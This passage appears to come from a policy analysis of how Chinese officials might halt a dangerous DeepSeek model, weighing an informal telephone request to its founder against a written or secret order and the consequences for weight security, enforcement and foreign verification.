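The safeguards on DeepSeek's own service do not come with the weights, as ChinaTechNews explains, so shutting down the official chatbot would leave only less protected versions in use. Other labs could also train a published model further, so if DeepSeek had already released an earlier model from the same programme, a halt would end DeepSeek's work but leave everyone else a good starting point.

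This makes the period before release unusually important. While the only copies are on machines that DeepSeek controls, officials can still stop the model from spreading by persuading a few people. DeepSeek's new policy helps slightly, because approval for its own online service no longer means approval to publish the weights. But the three risk tiers that 智东西 describes apply only to releases, so a very capable model could exist inside the company for months, where an intruder or a disgruntled employee might copy it.

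### Would a telephone call be enough?

The best argument that it would be enough is that Liang has unusual control over DeepSeek and strong reasons to comply. He needs no vote from investors or approval from a large parent company, and his researchers are used to following him. He also needs a great deal from the state over the next two years, including permission to list, electricity for a gigawatt of machines and a reliable supply of Chinese chips. A pause of a few weeks would do him little harm compared with losing those. He would be foolish to fight Xi's office over it, and he knows what happened to Jack Ma. Any founder in his position would understand the risk without an explicit threat.

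This argument is convincing for the first few days, and it explains why officials might never need to touch the power supply or mention detention. But it depends on Liang believing that the caller speaks for the national leadership and that the request is temporary. If a city official made the call, he might reasonably check with Beijing first. If he thought the halt would destroy the company's main work, he would have a much stronger reason to argue, delay or keep part of the research going.

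Critics of informal control can point out that it is imprecise. An official who does not understand the difference between training a model and testing it might ask DeepSeek to stop both, which would keep the company from finding out how dangerous the model was. An official afraid of going too far might accept a shorter pause than the leaders wanted. In either case, Beijing would depend on the lab for most of its information about whether the request had worked.

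The halt would also be easy to reverse. DeepSeek would still have the saved model, and the officials who had asked for the pause would move on to other problems. If an American company released a much better model a month later, Liang could argue that continuing had become a matter of national importance, and someone in Beijing would probably agree. A telephone call seems a good way to gain time while officials investigate. They would need a longer commitment from more people, backed by regular inspections, to address a danger that would still exist next year.

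### Why Beijing might avoid a written decision

Officials usually put something in writing soon after intervening in a company. Drafting an order against DeepSeek the following day would take almost no effort and would make the halt easier to enforce. If they didn't, they would probably have reasons beyond saving time.

One reason is that no law clearly covers such an order. Officials might have to invent a data violation, which would look weak if it became public. Another is that announcing DeepSeek had created something too dangerous to continue could cause embarrassment, frighten the public, lower the share prices of companies that had invested in the lab, and show foreign intelligence services where to look. Officials might also want to be able to deny the affair if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

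Most of these are reasons to avoid publicity, but officials can put an order in writing and keep it secret, as the science ministry did with the genomics company BGI. A secret order to DeepSeek could specify the model, the machines and the conditions for resuming, and inspectors could show it when they arrived. It would still leave the legal problem, and it would create a document that could leak. It would also make the officials who signed it responsible if they had stopped a harmless project. An oral request protects them from that, which may be the reason that matters most to the officials making the decision.

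Without a written decision, nobody could later establish who had ordered the halt, on what evidence, or whether DeepSeek had complied. Officials would have no precedent the next time a lab produced a worrying model. The limits of the halt would also be unclear. Even the one-line order against Meta's purchase of Manus applied only to that deal and let the business continue. Manus had raised another $500 million by October (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). After an unexplained telephone call, DeepSeek's investors would be much less sure what the company could still do.

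Other countries would lose even more from a secret halt. A published order would give foreign governments a date and a specific promise to compare with DeepSeek's later releases, though it would not prove that the machines were idle. If the company released a much larger model six weeks later, they would have good reason to ask whether it had obeyed. An American official trying to persuade American laboratories to slow down could also cite the order. If the halt were secret, that official would see only that DeepSeek's next model was late, which could just as easily mean that the company had run short of chips.
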